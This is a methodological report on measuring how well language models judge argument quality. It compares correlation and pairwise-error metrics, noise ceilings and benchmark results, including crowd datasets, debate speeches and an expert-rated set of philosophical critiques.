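If a model swaps the middle two of four arguments, it gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so Kendall's τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's ρ for the same mistake is 0.8, so a τ from one study is not directly comparable with a ρ from another. Kendall's τ equals 1 − 2e, where e is the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.33 means that the model orders about a third of the pairs wrongly.

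*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this error rate. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on philosophy, AI safety and similar subjects, and most of the texts have several critiques. Experts gave each critique an overall rating from 0 to 1. For each pair of critiques of the same text, a model's error is 0 if it orders them as the expert did, 1 if it reverses them and ½ if it rates them equally.

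Cooper and colleagues then weight each error by the difference between the expert's two ratings. If an expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them adds 0.02 to the total, and one that rates them equally adds 0.01. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 would add 0.8. To get the weighted pairwise error rate, they divide the total by the number of pairs for that text and then average over all the texts. They argue that a mistake about two nearly equal critiques matters less, and may not be a mistake at all, since the expert's ratings are not exact to within 0.02.

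These measures can give conflicting results even for four arguments. In this invented example, people rate arguments A, B, C and D, and three models predict those ratings.

| | A | B | C | D | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's τ | Weighted error rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | | | |
| Model P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
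| Model Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Model R | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Model P finds the one good argument but reverses the order of the three weak ones. Model Q swaps the top two. Model R puts all four in the right order but rates the weak ones far too highly. R is the best model and P the worst by Kendall's τ, but this ranking is reversed by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's scores and people's. Q beats P on both rank correlations because swapping the top two arguments puts only one pair in the wrong order, while reversing the three weak ones puts three pairs in the wrong order. But P is better than Q for finding the single best argument.

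*Learning to Rank with BERT for Argument Quality* (Favreau, 2022) recommends normalised discounted cumulative gain for search engines that show only a few results. This measure gives a model credit for each good argument it lists, with less credit for those further down, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. A mistake near the bottom of a long list therefore has very little effect on the score.

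A model can also agree with people on many individual comparisons and still produce a bad ranking. Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.38 between Mistral-22B's choices and people's choices on pairs of arguments, but the ranking built from the model's choices had a correlation of −0.09 with the human ranking. The model often chose whichever argument came second. People had preferred that one in about 40% of pairs, so choosing by position produces some matches regardless of which argument is better. The kappa also looks too high, because they report 0.29 for a baseline that answered at random, when a measure corrected for chance should give about 0.

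### Hedged ratings and easy cases

Models can lower their squared error by avoiding extreme ratings. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, every human rating is 0 or 1, and a model judges correctly 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83², or about 0.16, although the model is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. A model that only guesses does best by rating everything 0.5. On the real data, only a few of the leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error than a constant rating equal to the dataset's average, which was slightly above 0.3.

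A model that is right 80% of the time should hedge, and someone deciding how far to trust a single rating would prefer that it did. But hedging does little to help a researcher learn whether the model can tell better critiques from worse ones.

A similar problem arises when a model misjudges the average rating. Suppose two models can't tell good critiques from bad ones, and one rates every critique 0.3 while the other rates every one 0.6. If the human average is 0.3, the second model's mean squared error is 0.09 higher, only because its guess about the average was worse. Cooper and colleagues suggest adjusting each model's ratings to match the distribution of the human ratings before comparing models. Rank-based measures avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

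Adding easy cases can make average absolute error less informative. Suppose a text has one excellent critique, which experts rate 1, and three hopeless ones, which they rate 0. A model that rates all four 0 has an average error of 0.25. A better model, which rates the good critique 1 and each of the others 0.05, has an average error of about 0.04. With 99 hopeless critiques instead of three, the first model's average error drops to 0.01, while the better model's rises to about 0.05. Small, meaningless differences in the ratings of bad critiques now outweigh the failure to recognise the good one. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with multiple-choice tests, where extra questions with correct answers cannot make the result less informative. The weighted pairwise error rate is safer here because the better model never ranks a hopeless critique above the good one, so its error is 0 however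 many hopeless critiques there are.

Pairwise measures have their own costs. They cannot use a text with only one critique, which rules out 163 of the 442 texts in the dataset, and they cannot show whether a rating of 0.9 from a model means what it means from an expert. That matters if, for example, a model is supposed to recognise when it has written a very strong critique. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a custom loss that compares ratings directly. It adds up the absolute differences between the model's ratings and the expert's, with these weights:

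| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | How good the critique is as a whole | 0.5 |
| Centrality × strength | How important the point under attack is, multiplied by how far the attack succeeds | 0.2 |
| Correctness | How far the critique's claims are true | 0.1 |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading | 0.1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the text | 0.05 |
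| Single issue | How far it keeps to one objection | 0.05 |

The loss uses the product of centrality and strength because experts often cannot say whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. The product is the same whether an expert rates centrality 0.5 and strength 0.8 or the reverse. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted 0.5 each, because an expert who doesn't understand a critique cannot reliably rate the rest.

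In one case from the dataset, an expert gave a critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, and the model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9. They agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73, out of a possible 1.

Because the custom loss uses absolute instead of squared differences, it does not reward hedging in the way described above. For the model that is right 80% of the time, answering 0.17 and 0.83 would raise the average absolute error from 0.20 to 0.30. But the loss still depends on how high a model's ratings are overall, and many easy critiques can outweigh the important ones.

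Researchers use different measures even for this dataset. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Pearson correlations for an enlarged version called LMCA. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a model trained on the same data, relies mainly on the weighted pairwise error rate. Pearson correlation ignores a model's overall level of ratings, so it avoids part of the calibration problem. But one outstanding argument can largely determine the correlation, as happens with models P and Q.

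### The highest correlation a model could reach

If human scores contain error, the highest correlation with them that a model can be expected to reach is below 1 and is called the noise ceiling. Gretz and colleagues do not give a noise ceiling for IBM-30k, so the estimate below is this report's own calculation from their split-half correlation of 0.42.

Suppose each score consists of a true value, meaning the average that an unlimited number of similar workers would give, plus random error. Two groups of five workers share the true value but not the error, so the correlation between their scores is the share of the variation that comes from true values. This share is called the reliability. For five votes it is 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for error. Averaging ten votes instead of five halves the variation due to error, to 0.29, and leaves the true variation unchanged. The reliability of the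 full ten-vote scores is therefore

0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.29) = 0.59

This step is called the Spearman–Brown correction. The noise ceiling is the square root of the result, √0.59, or about 0.77. The square root is used because a perfect model would predict the true values, so only one of the two sets of scores would contain error. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the same square-root rule for people's ratings of word meanings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the whole procedure to ratings of how safe places look in images and gets a ceiling of 0.737, with an average of 7.4 ratings per image.

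Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling corrects it for noise in the votes. A model that correlated with the IBM-30k scores at 0.50 would correlate with the true values at about 0.65 (0.50/0.77).

Two other figures support the estimate. The figure of 0.42 implies a reliability of about 0.13 for a single vote, close to the average kappa of 0.12 that IBM calculated in a different way. Starting from that kappa instead would give a ceiling of 0.76. Toledo and colleagues' split-half correlation of 0.53, from groups of at least seven workers, implies a reliability of about 0.14 per vote. Workers who answered the same question about other arguments were therefore about equally consistent.

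The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that both groups of five are equally accurate, and that weighted averages behave like ordinary ones. It also assumes the error is about the same size for all arguments, which is only roughly true of yes-or-no votes because they vary less when nearly everyone agrees. The ceiling applies to Pearson correlations over the whole dataset and could be higher or lower for a subset. For example, a test set of only the best and worst arguments would have more true variation and a higher ceiling.

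A typical worker would fall far short of 0.77. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar gap for tests of spoken language, where a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with the average fluency rating of 80 trained raters, but one rater reaches only about 0.60. For a single new worker judging the arguments in IBM-30k, the same formula, the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the average's reliability, gives √(0.13 × 0.59), or about 0.28. A model could therefore predict the crowd's scores much better than a typical worker and still be well below the ceiling.

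Biases that workers share do not lower the ceiling, because they are part of the true value as defined here. If nearly all of IBM's workers overrate confident phrasing, a model would have to learn that preference to reach 0.77.

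## Comparing models with crowd and annotator ratings

Models trained on a crowd's scores can predict its ratings of new arguments moderately well. Models given only instructions have mostly done worse on short arguments, although some agree with people about long speeches as well as people agree with each other. The newest models in these comparisons date from the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

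### Models trained on IBM-30k

Gretz and colleagues used IBM-30k to fine-tune BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it to take a topic and an argument and predict the crowd's score as a number between 0 and 1, minimizing the squared error. On topics absent from the training data, its predictions correlated with the weighted-average scores at 0.52 (Pearson) and 0.48 (Spearman). Argument length alone correlated with those scores at about 0.21. When the researchers tested only arguments from the highest and lowest tenths of the scores, BERT's correlation rose to about 0.7. Some of that rise comes from the higher noise ceiling for such extreme arguments.

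A correlation of 0.52 is about two-thirds of the estimated noise ceiling of 0.77, and well above the 0.28 estimated for one new worker.

IBM let other researchers use the model through an online service until May 2024. After it closed, Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt the model from its published description. Their version's scores reached a Pearson correlation of 0.536 with the crowd ratings after two passes through the training data. A third pass lowered this to 0.494 because the model had begun to overfit the training data. They had saved the original model's scores for about 1,100 sentences from debate websites, and the new model's scores for these sentences correlated with them at 0.90. The two models' scores correlate far more strongly with each other than with the crowd ratings, so training seems to extract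 a stable pattern from noisy votes. Neither model learned to recognise arguments, however, since both gave medium scores to some sentences that contained hardly any argument.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, tried to improve on this kind of training for arguments of similar quality. They kept IBM's split of 49 topics for training, 7 for tuning and 15 for testing. Their method, contrastive learning, adjusts the list of numbers that a model uses to represent each argument. The program takes 32 arguments at a time, sorts them by crowd score and divides them into four groups of eight. Training then makes the representations within each of the two middle groups more alike and less like those of all the other arguments. This goal got 80% of the weight in training, and predicting the crowd's scores got the other 20%. The resulting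 model beat earlier ones, including Favreau's combination of several ranking models, overall and on pairs with close scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, without training them. They showed each model three or ten arguments with their crowd scores and asked it to rate new ones or to choose the better of two. Both models could identify the best and worst arguments, but they were worse than the contrastive model at scoring quality and at choosing between arguments with close scores. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the GPT-3.5 models miss subtle differences.

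Unreliable labels may also explain part of the weakness on close pairs. The scores in the closest pairs tested differed by less than 0.25, and at that distance IBM's scores often disagree with new workers' choices, so many of these pairs have no reliable right answer. A trained model can still do better on them than a prompted model because it can learn the crowd's preferences from 20,974 arguments, while a prompted model gets at most ten examples.

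### Models as annotators on fifteen dimensions

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could replace trained annotators. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 scored the 304 arguments that experts had scored for Wachsmuth and colleagues, using the same fifteen dimensions and three-point scale. The researchers also recruited 108 students and gave them simpler definitions of the dimensions. For local acceptability, students judged whether each reason was believable on its own. Each model scored every argument at least three times, and the researchers treated each run as a separate annotator.

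Runs of the same model agreed with each other much more than people did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 to 0.99 for PaLM 2, depending on the instructions. The students' figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed best when an argument had more than three. Three runs of one model resemble one person answering three times, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are good, though Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe it as a sign of potential reliability.

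The comparison with models included only arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had scored the same. The experts were unanimous on 134 arguments for overall quality and 53 for appropriateness. On these clearer cases, PaLM 2's agreement with people reached 0.71 for appropriateness and for global relevance. GPT-3.5 agreed with people less, and on local and global sufficiency it disagreed with the experts more than would be expected by chance.

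Local sufficiency matters most here because it is the dimension closest to validity. The experts were unanimous on every argument in the comparison, so disagreement among them can't explain GPT-3.5's failure on this dimension. But alpha treats a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium scores when it had the experts' definitions, so it may have ranked the arguments sensibly while using a different part of the scale.

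Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend using models as additional annotators, because adding five sets of PaLM 2 scores to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. The results with fewer sets weaken the case. Adding one set lowered alpha to 0.37, and adding two brought it back to 0.40. Alpha rose above the experts' own figure only with several PaLM 2 runs in the pool. Those runs agree with each other almost regardless of the argument, so adding them raises alpha in the same way that adding copies of a single opinion would.

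### Twelve models and 13,952 pairs

In May 2026, Ocampo and colleagues published a test of 12 open-weight models with between 7 and 104 billion parameters. They used Webis-ArgQuality-20, which Gienapp and colleagues released in 2020. It has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairs of these arguments. For each pair, a crowd worker had chosen the better argument, or called a tie, on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

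Ocampo and colleagues gave each model the same choices under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question, such as which argument was "logically stronger". In the second, it also included three examples from the same topic, one for each possible answer. In the third, it included a list of sub-dimensions to consider. They asked each question three times, took the majority answer, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into a ranking.

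Llama-70B, a model from Meta, did best when given examples. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the workers' ranking and a Kendall's τ of 0.327, so it put about a third of pairs in the wrong order. It gave the same answer as the worker on 52.9% of pairs, compared with 46.9% for always answering "A", the workers' most common choice. The workers called about 16% of pairs ties and Llama-70B rarely did, which accounts for some of its errors. When a worker picked a winner, Llama-70B picked the same one 61% to 63% of the time.

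The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families, all without examples.

| Family | Smaller model | Spearman | Agreement | Larger model | Spearman | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 0.26 | 42.7% | 70B | 0.44 | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.33 | 47.5% | 72B | 0.47 | 50.8% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | −0.03 | 39.1% | 32B | 0.38 | 42.4% |
| Command-R | 7B | 0.36 | 46.3% | 104B | 0.36 | 47.1% |
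| Mistral | 7B | 0.23 | 26.9% | 22B | −0.09 | 42.9% |

Larger models ranked arguments better in three families, equally well in Command-R's and worse in Mistral's. Agreement with the workers can also be a misleading guide to ranking quality. Mistral-7B agreed with them less often than random answers did, because it called more than two-thirds of the pairs ties, yet it produced a better ranking than Mistral-22B. A tie counts as one win for each side and barely affects a ranking, so the few choices Mistral-7B made were enough to determine the order.

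### Why random answers got a kappa of 0.286

Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B and call this moderate agreement, but the 0.286 they report for random answers shows that their kappas are too high. A judge who picks at random, with equal odds, from "A", "B" and "tie" will match a worker a third of the time, whatever the worker prefers. The random baseline matched 35.8% of the labels, which gives a kappa of (0.358 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 0.04. The baseline that always answers "A" should get exactly 0, since all of its matches are due to chance, but its reported kappas run from 0.41 to 0.44. The paper doesn't explain how the kappas were calculated.

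The published shares of each answer make it possible to correct for chance agreement. On logical quality, Llama-70B answered "A" for 65% of pairs, "B" for 31% and "tie" for 4%, while the workers' shares were 45%, 41% and 14%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65 × 0.45 + 0.31 × 0.41 + 0.04 × 0.14, or about 0.42. Actual agreement was 0.53, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. Kappa is almost the same for rhetorical and dialectical quality.

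The agreement percentages contain a smaller discrepancy. The workers chose "A" for 43.2% of pairs on average, yet the baseline that always answers "A" is reported to agree with them on 46.9%. Llama-70B's lead over this baseline is therefore somewhere between 6 and 10 percentage points. The rank correlations don't depend on kappa and are better evidence that the model's judgments partly reflected what the workers valued.

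### ArgBench and pairs from IBM-30k

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into a benchmark of 46 tasks and tests eleven models on it. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, it reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best overall. With four examples per task, it averaged 0.477 on argument quality, compared with 0.560 on reasoning about arguments, 0.597 on finding arguments in texts and 0.664 on tasks such as identifying an argument's stance.

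Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality is the hardest of these skills. The averages are only roughly comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced task with two answers and about 0.17 on one with six, and the quality tasks include both kinds.

One of the quality tasks uses IBM-30k. For each argument the researchers drew another on the same topic, and the model had to say whether the first was "better" or "worse" than the second. They set no minimum difference in score, so many pairs must have been nearly equal. Their error analysis gives macro F1 for three models:

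| Model | Question only | With four examples | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.507 | 0.454 | 0.515 |
| Mistral-22b | 0.517 | 0.477 | 0.417 |

All of these scores are close to chance. Qwen3-32b's chain-of-thought result is mostly random because the model ran out of space before reaching an answer in 76% of cases across the quality tasks, and the researchers assigned a random label to each of those cases.

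Converting BERT's earlier correlation to pairwise accuracy allows a rough comparison with Llama-3.3-70b. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. BERT's correlation of 0.52 then corresponds to about 67% of pairs, a model at the noise ceiling would get about 78%, and choosing the longer argument, with its correlation of 0.21, would get about 57%. Llama-3.3-70b's best F1 of 0.546 corresponds to roughly 55%, if it used both answers about equally often. These conversions are approximate, since the crowd's scores do not follow a bell curve and the correlations cover arguments from different topics. Even so, Llama-3.3-70b, which is far larger than BERT but was not trained on IBM-30k, seems to have done worse than BERT and no better than a rule that looks only at length.

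### Preferences for one answer

Some of these errors come from models favouring one answer regardless of the arguments. Across the three ArgBench tasks that compare two texts, Mistral-22b answered "better" 89% of the time without examples and 93% with them. Llama-3.3-70b answered "better" 49% of the time without examples, but 76% with four. Ajjour and colleagues describe this as a preference for positive labels.

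In this format "better" always means that the first text is better, so a preference for the word looks the same as a preference for the first position. Ocampo and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral-22b, and when given no examples it chose "B", the second argument, for about 90% of pairs. A fixed preference for one position would not reverse between the studies. The bias seems to come from particular answer words or some other feature of the wording, though the two studies also used different arguments.

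Other models in the Bradley–Terry study also chose one answer much more often than the other, while the workers chose "A" and "B" almost equally often. When given a list of logical criteria, Command-R-104B chose "A" for 84% of pairs and "B" for 10%. When given examples, Mistral-7B chose "B" for 95% of pairs on logical quality and "A" for 85% on rhetorical quality.

Some models favour the middle of a rating scale. Mistral-22b gave the middle label in 83% of cases on ArgBench's two rating tasks, and Ajjour and colleagues suggest that it was choosing the safe option. GPT-3.5 had also given mostly medium scores in 2024.

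Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reveal any of these habits. OLMo2-7B gave identical answers in all three runs of the Bradley–Terry study, but its rankings did not correlate positively with the workers'.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Llama-70B's rankings matched the workers' about equally well on all three kinds of quality, with Spearman correlations of 0.479 for logic, 0.488 for rhetoric and 0.464 for dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues infer that none of the three was harder to judge than the others.

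Another possibility is that neither the model nor the workers distinguished the dimensions very well. If both rated each argument on a general impression, that alone would make the three correlations similar. The instructions made this likely because, in the condition where Llama-70B did best, they differed between dimensions by only one undefined adverb. Even experts have trouble separating the dimensions, since their scores for cogency and effectiveness are strongly correlated.

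Comparing Llama-70B's logical ranking with the workers' rhetorical ranking could help decide between these explanations. If the two matched as closely as the model's and workers' logical rankings do, the score for logic would be no evidence that the model had judged logic in particular. Ocampo and colleagues do not report this comparison, although they acknowledge that rhetoric may affect a model's logical judgements.

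### Debate speeches

Models have come closer to human ratings on longer texts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches averaging about 614 words. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, its system for debating people. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and various programs produced the rest. One program simply strung together arguments from IBM-30k. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

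The researchers compared models with people in two ways. First, they took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one of the two with a model, and checked whether agreement fell. Some models did as well as the person they replaced, and Qwen-72B did better. Second, they used a version of Kendall's tau to compare each model's ordering of all the speeches with the order of their average human ratings. On both measures, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly and larger ones generally did better, though there were exceptions, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which reproduced the human order poorly.

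Matching an individual annotator is a modest achievement when annotators often disagree with each other, and it can also depend on imitating how people use the scale. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individuals better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B did, although the larger model ranked the speeches better. Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the smaller model's scores, which was closer to that of people's scores. Strong models gave lower scores than people did, mainly to speeches written by programs. Qwen-72B gave the human-written speeches about 4 on average, as the annotators did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average for those speeches.

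Model size helped more here than on ArgBench's quality tasks, where larger models scored between 0.025 lower and 0.062 higher than smaller ones from the same family. The speeches are probably an easier test. They range from expert debating to rambling GPT-2 text, so they differ widely in quality, and an average of fifteen ratings contains less noise than a single vote. Longer texts also give a capable model more evidence to use. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

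Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The best judge from each of five model families, including those from companies other than OpenAI, rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so it is unknown whether people would agree. GPT-4.1's speeches may have scored higher because they were tidier, with neat paragraphs, three clear arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking.

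### Noisy labels and shared taste

A model can score low because the human labels are unreliable. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how often a second worker would have agreed. Llama-70B's 52.9% could therefore be far below the best achievable score or quite close to it. The ranking is more reliable than the single votes because each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, but we can't calculate its noise ceiling without repeated votes.

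Noise can't fully explain the results on IBM-30k, because it affects BERT as much as Llama-3.3-70b, and BERT still did better. BERT had been trained to predict this crowd's ratings, while the prompted models in ArgBench had very little information about what the crowd was judging. Their instructions asked which argument was better "in terms of quality", but left out the crowd's scenario of a friend preparing a speech and didn't give the arguments' topic. Experts had found that high-rated and low-rated arguments in IBM-30k differed most in how far they helped settle the issue, which is hard to judge without knowing the issue. A low score may therefore mean that a model applied a different standard from the crowd's or that it judged badly by any standard, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

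Agreement between models is just as hard to interpret. Llama-70B's ranking of the Webis arguments correlated at 0.82 with that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, while each correlated with the workers' ranking at less than 0.48. Both models may be detecting real quality that the workers' noisy votes obscure, or they may have learned the same preferences from similar training texts. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that combining different models might work better than relying on Llama-70B alone. That would help if the models' errors are independent, but averaging would not remove a bias they share.

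High agreement with people has the same weakness. A model can match a crowd's preference for the turtle argument over the valid one about oil without checking whether either conclusion follows. Asking specifically for logical quality does not remove the problem. Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might give a flawed argument a high score for logic because it is phrased confidently, a mistake that would go unnoticed if the workers made it too.

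## Comparing models with expert ratings

Crowd workers gave each argument in IBM-30k a quick yes or no. Cooper and colleagues had a few researchers judge how much a critique damages the position it attacks, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text. Agreement with the researchers' ratings is better evidence that a model can follow reasoning, because the researchers were checking the reasoning. The best models of 2025 did much better than chance on this dataset but not as well as the researchers' colleagues, and models have improved since. But in August 2026, when other researchers asked models to choose between research proposals, nearly all the models did no better than guessing.

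### Judging arguments about disputed questions

The dataset is about what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. Nobody can look up or test the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it.

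When a philosophical question has no known answer, researchers cannot mark a model's conclusion right or wrong. Cooper and colleagues therefore test how well the model judges arguments. They assume that people disagree less about how good an argument is than about the answer, and that judging arguments well helps people reach better answers. They also think an argument is easier to judge as a reply to a particular text than on its own.

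Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down if the amount of welfare is infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. If she has limited her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant. If she has already explained why the theory clashes with intuition, pointing out the clash adds little. A reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

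In support, Cooper and colleagues observe that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but opponents often agree on which arguments are important. This support is only indirect, because two people can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it succeeds.

Most of the texts in the 2025 dataset, called positions, come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and the rest come from sources such as students' coursework and models. Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult critiques, the researchers had models generate many, had their best model judges rate them, and picked by hand from those the judges disagreed on.

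### What the seven ratings mean

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. One of these, centrality, is how much the position would weaken if the claims the critique attacks were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z, which follows from either, therefore has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because if X is false, the chance of Z falls from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third.

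Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. If its strength is 0.5, someone who fully believed those claims should now believe them half as much. Multiplying centrality by strength gives how far the critique refutes the whole position.

Raters often disagree about how much of a critique's merit to score as centrality and how much as strength. For example, one position is that elections should use approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because they need not vote tactically. One critique is that a voter who likes A and B but hates C must still guess whether C could win before deciding whether to vote for B. Four raters gave this critique strengths from 0.55 to 0.94, but their products of centrality and strength ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and their overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35.

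Correctness covers every claim in the critique, even those that don't matter to the position. A dense proof can score 1 for clarity if a patient reader can work out exactly what it means. Dead weight includes empty remarks, such as complaining that the position ignores complexities without naming any, but not bad arguments. The single-issue rating doesn't measure quality.

Raters calculate the overall rating by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting the result for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation surrounded by rambling, mistaken text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

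The rubric also has rules against rewarding empty critiques. A critique gets no extra strength for claiming that most philosophers reject a view or for stating an objection more confidently. If a critique's only objection is that a policy could have other downsides, it should probably get a strength of 0, since anyone who proposes a policy knows that already. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest.

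These rules tie the ratings much more closely to reasoning than IBM's question about a friend's speech did, but the ratings still don't isolate validity. A critique can score high on strength by showing either that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, and the ratings don't show which.

### A valid argument and two critiques

One position in the dataset rejects the doctrine that claims about what ought to be can't be derived from claims about what is. Its counterexample is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises are purely descriptive, since the first reports a belief and the second is that all her beliefs are true.

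The argument is valid, and both of the following critiques accept this. What they deny is that both premises are descriptive.

| | Bad critique | Good critique |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The first premise already contains an "ought" | The second premise is a claim about what people ought to do |
| Centrality (three experts) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
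| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The bad critique is wrong because reporting a belief doesn't require sharing it. A person who thinks that nobody ought to do anything could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry. The good critique correctly points out that the argument works only if the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

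Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rated the bad critique 0.9 overall. In its reasoning, it noted that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", which is nearly enough to reject the critique. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. When they showed models examples first, the models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

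Opus 4 correctly accepted that Aunt Dahlia's argument is valid but misunderstood a premise. A test of validity alone would not have caught this mistake.

The experts' ratings can be wrong too. Two of the three gave the bad critique 0 for correctness, which the rubric reserves for critiques in which every statement is wrong. But the critique correctly says that the argument is valid.

### How far the raters agreed

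Four researchers rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions to find out how well they agreed. A fifth rated 43 of the critiques and a sixth rated 23. At first, none of them could see the others' ratings. They then discussed their differences and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

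Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the average of the final ratings. They used a custom loss, which is a weighted average of the differences on each dimension. The raters' losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model they tested, had a loss of 0.169. This comparison favours the raters, because the average includes each rater's own revised scores.

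Another comparison avoids that problem. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of those. The table shows how far the colleagues' and GPT-5's ratings were from Cooper's first ratings.

| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
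| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three colleagues agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models of 2025 were beginning to approach expert performance on this dataset.

Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Raters also sometimes misjudged what share of a critique's claims were correct, which was easy to fix. In the great majority of cases, discussion brought the ratings to within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is direct evidence, though from only one case, that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

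Three large disagreements remained. One was about interpretation, and the raters continued to find each other's readings implausible.

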